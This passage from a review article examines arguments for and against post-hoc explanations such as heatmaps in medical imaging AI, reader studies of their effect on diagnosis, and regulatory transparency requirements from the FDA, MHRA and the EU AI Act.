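The claim about finding faults is the strongest part of the reply, and the COVID-19 studies support it. However, it supports giving explanations to developers and auditors, which Ghassemi and her colleagues had already accepted. Cinà and colleagues concede the main point about explaining individual patients' images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a heatmap marks a kidney, nobody can be sure that the model recognised a kidney. They think individual explanations work better with health records, where a doctor can judge whether a high glucose value is a sensible reason. Their argument therefore gives little support for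 showing heatmaps to radiologists.

They also write that thorough evaluation is often already the norm, but the evidence on imaging devices suggests otherwise. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of devices with FDA marketing approval in which only 33 of 717 radiology products had undergone prospective testing, and only 56 had been tested with a human user. Critics want validation to replace explanations, but for most products on the market, much of that validation has not been done. This is a reason to demand more testing, but it does not show that a heatmap can replace testing.

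*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations are no "silver bullet" but argues that they are a useful way to deal with opaque models.

Another reply concerns the patient's right to contest a decision. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Suppose a hospital ranks patients for an operation partly by a network's reading of their scans. A patient near the bottom of the list could challenge her place if she learned that the network had relied on an old, healed fracture. The network's accuracy across all patients would not give her grounds for that challenge.

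This argument does not depend on explanations making doctors more accurate, so the disappointing reader studies do not refute it. The explanation must be faithful, though. If the heatmap marks the fracture when the network relied on the scanner's label, the patient will contest the wrong thing. The argument is also stronger for allocation than for diagnosis, because a patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask a radiologist to look at the scan again.

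In a 2026 framework in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Savage and colleagues set practical conditions for an explanation. It must be technically robust, which includes locating real abnormalities and passing sanity checks, and it must suit its users and the task. A box is enough to show free air in the abdomen. A model that estimates a child's bone age has no single abnormality to mark, so similar cases or counterfactual images would work better. A system that stages lung cancer might need to mark the tumour and suspicious lymph nodes, measure them, and describe in words whether the tumour has invaded the lung's lining.

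The framework addresses some of the criticism, since it would rule out heatmaps that fail basic tests. Matching the explanation to the task is also sensible, though researchers have yet to show that it improves diagnosis. Savage and colleagues' proposal to adapt explanations to each user, by training systems on feedback about style, detail and timing, is riskier. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser's group, doctors liked written explanations best, but when the AI was wrong they were less accurate with them than with heatmaps. A system that learned from doctors' preferences could therefore become more persuasive without becoming safer. Developers would also have to train it on whether doctors reached the right diagnosis.

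### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for transparency, which is broader than an explanation of each output. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under the principles, manufacturers should tell users what the device is for, how they developed it, how well it performs and what its limits are. They should also describe the logic behind its output when that is available. The principles are not legally binding, and this last condition allows for devices whose output cannot be explained.

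According to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025), the American College of Radiology supported a resolution at the American Medical Association calling for transparency in how models reach decisions. The association did not adopt it, saying its existing policies already dealt with AI.

The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in medical devices for cancer diagnosis as high-risk, as Fotopoulos and colleagues explain. The provider must make such a system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly, supply clear instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is named in the Act. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed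 postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Ud Din and colleagues warn regulators against assuming that any explanation makes AI safer. The Act does not rest on that assumption, since it does not require a heatmap or any other post-hoc method. A manufacturer could help hospitals interpret an output by warning them when the model is unreliable and publishing error rates for different patient groups, which is close to what Ghassemi asks for. But a heatmap costs less to add than a trial, and a manufacturer that wants to look transparent may be tempted to add one and do nothing more.
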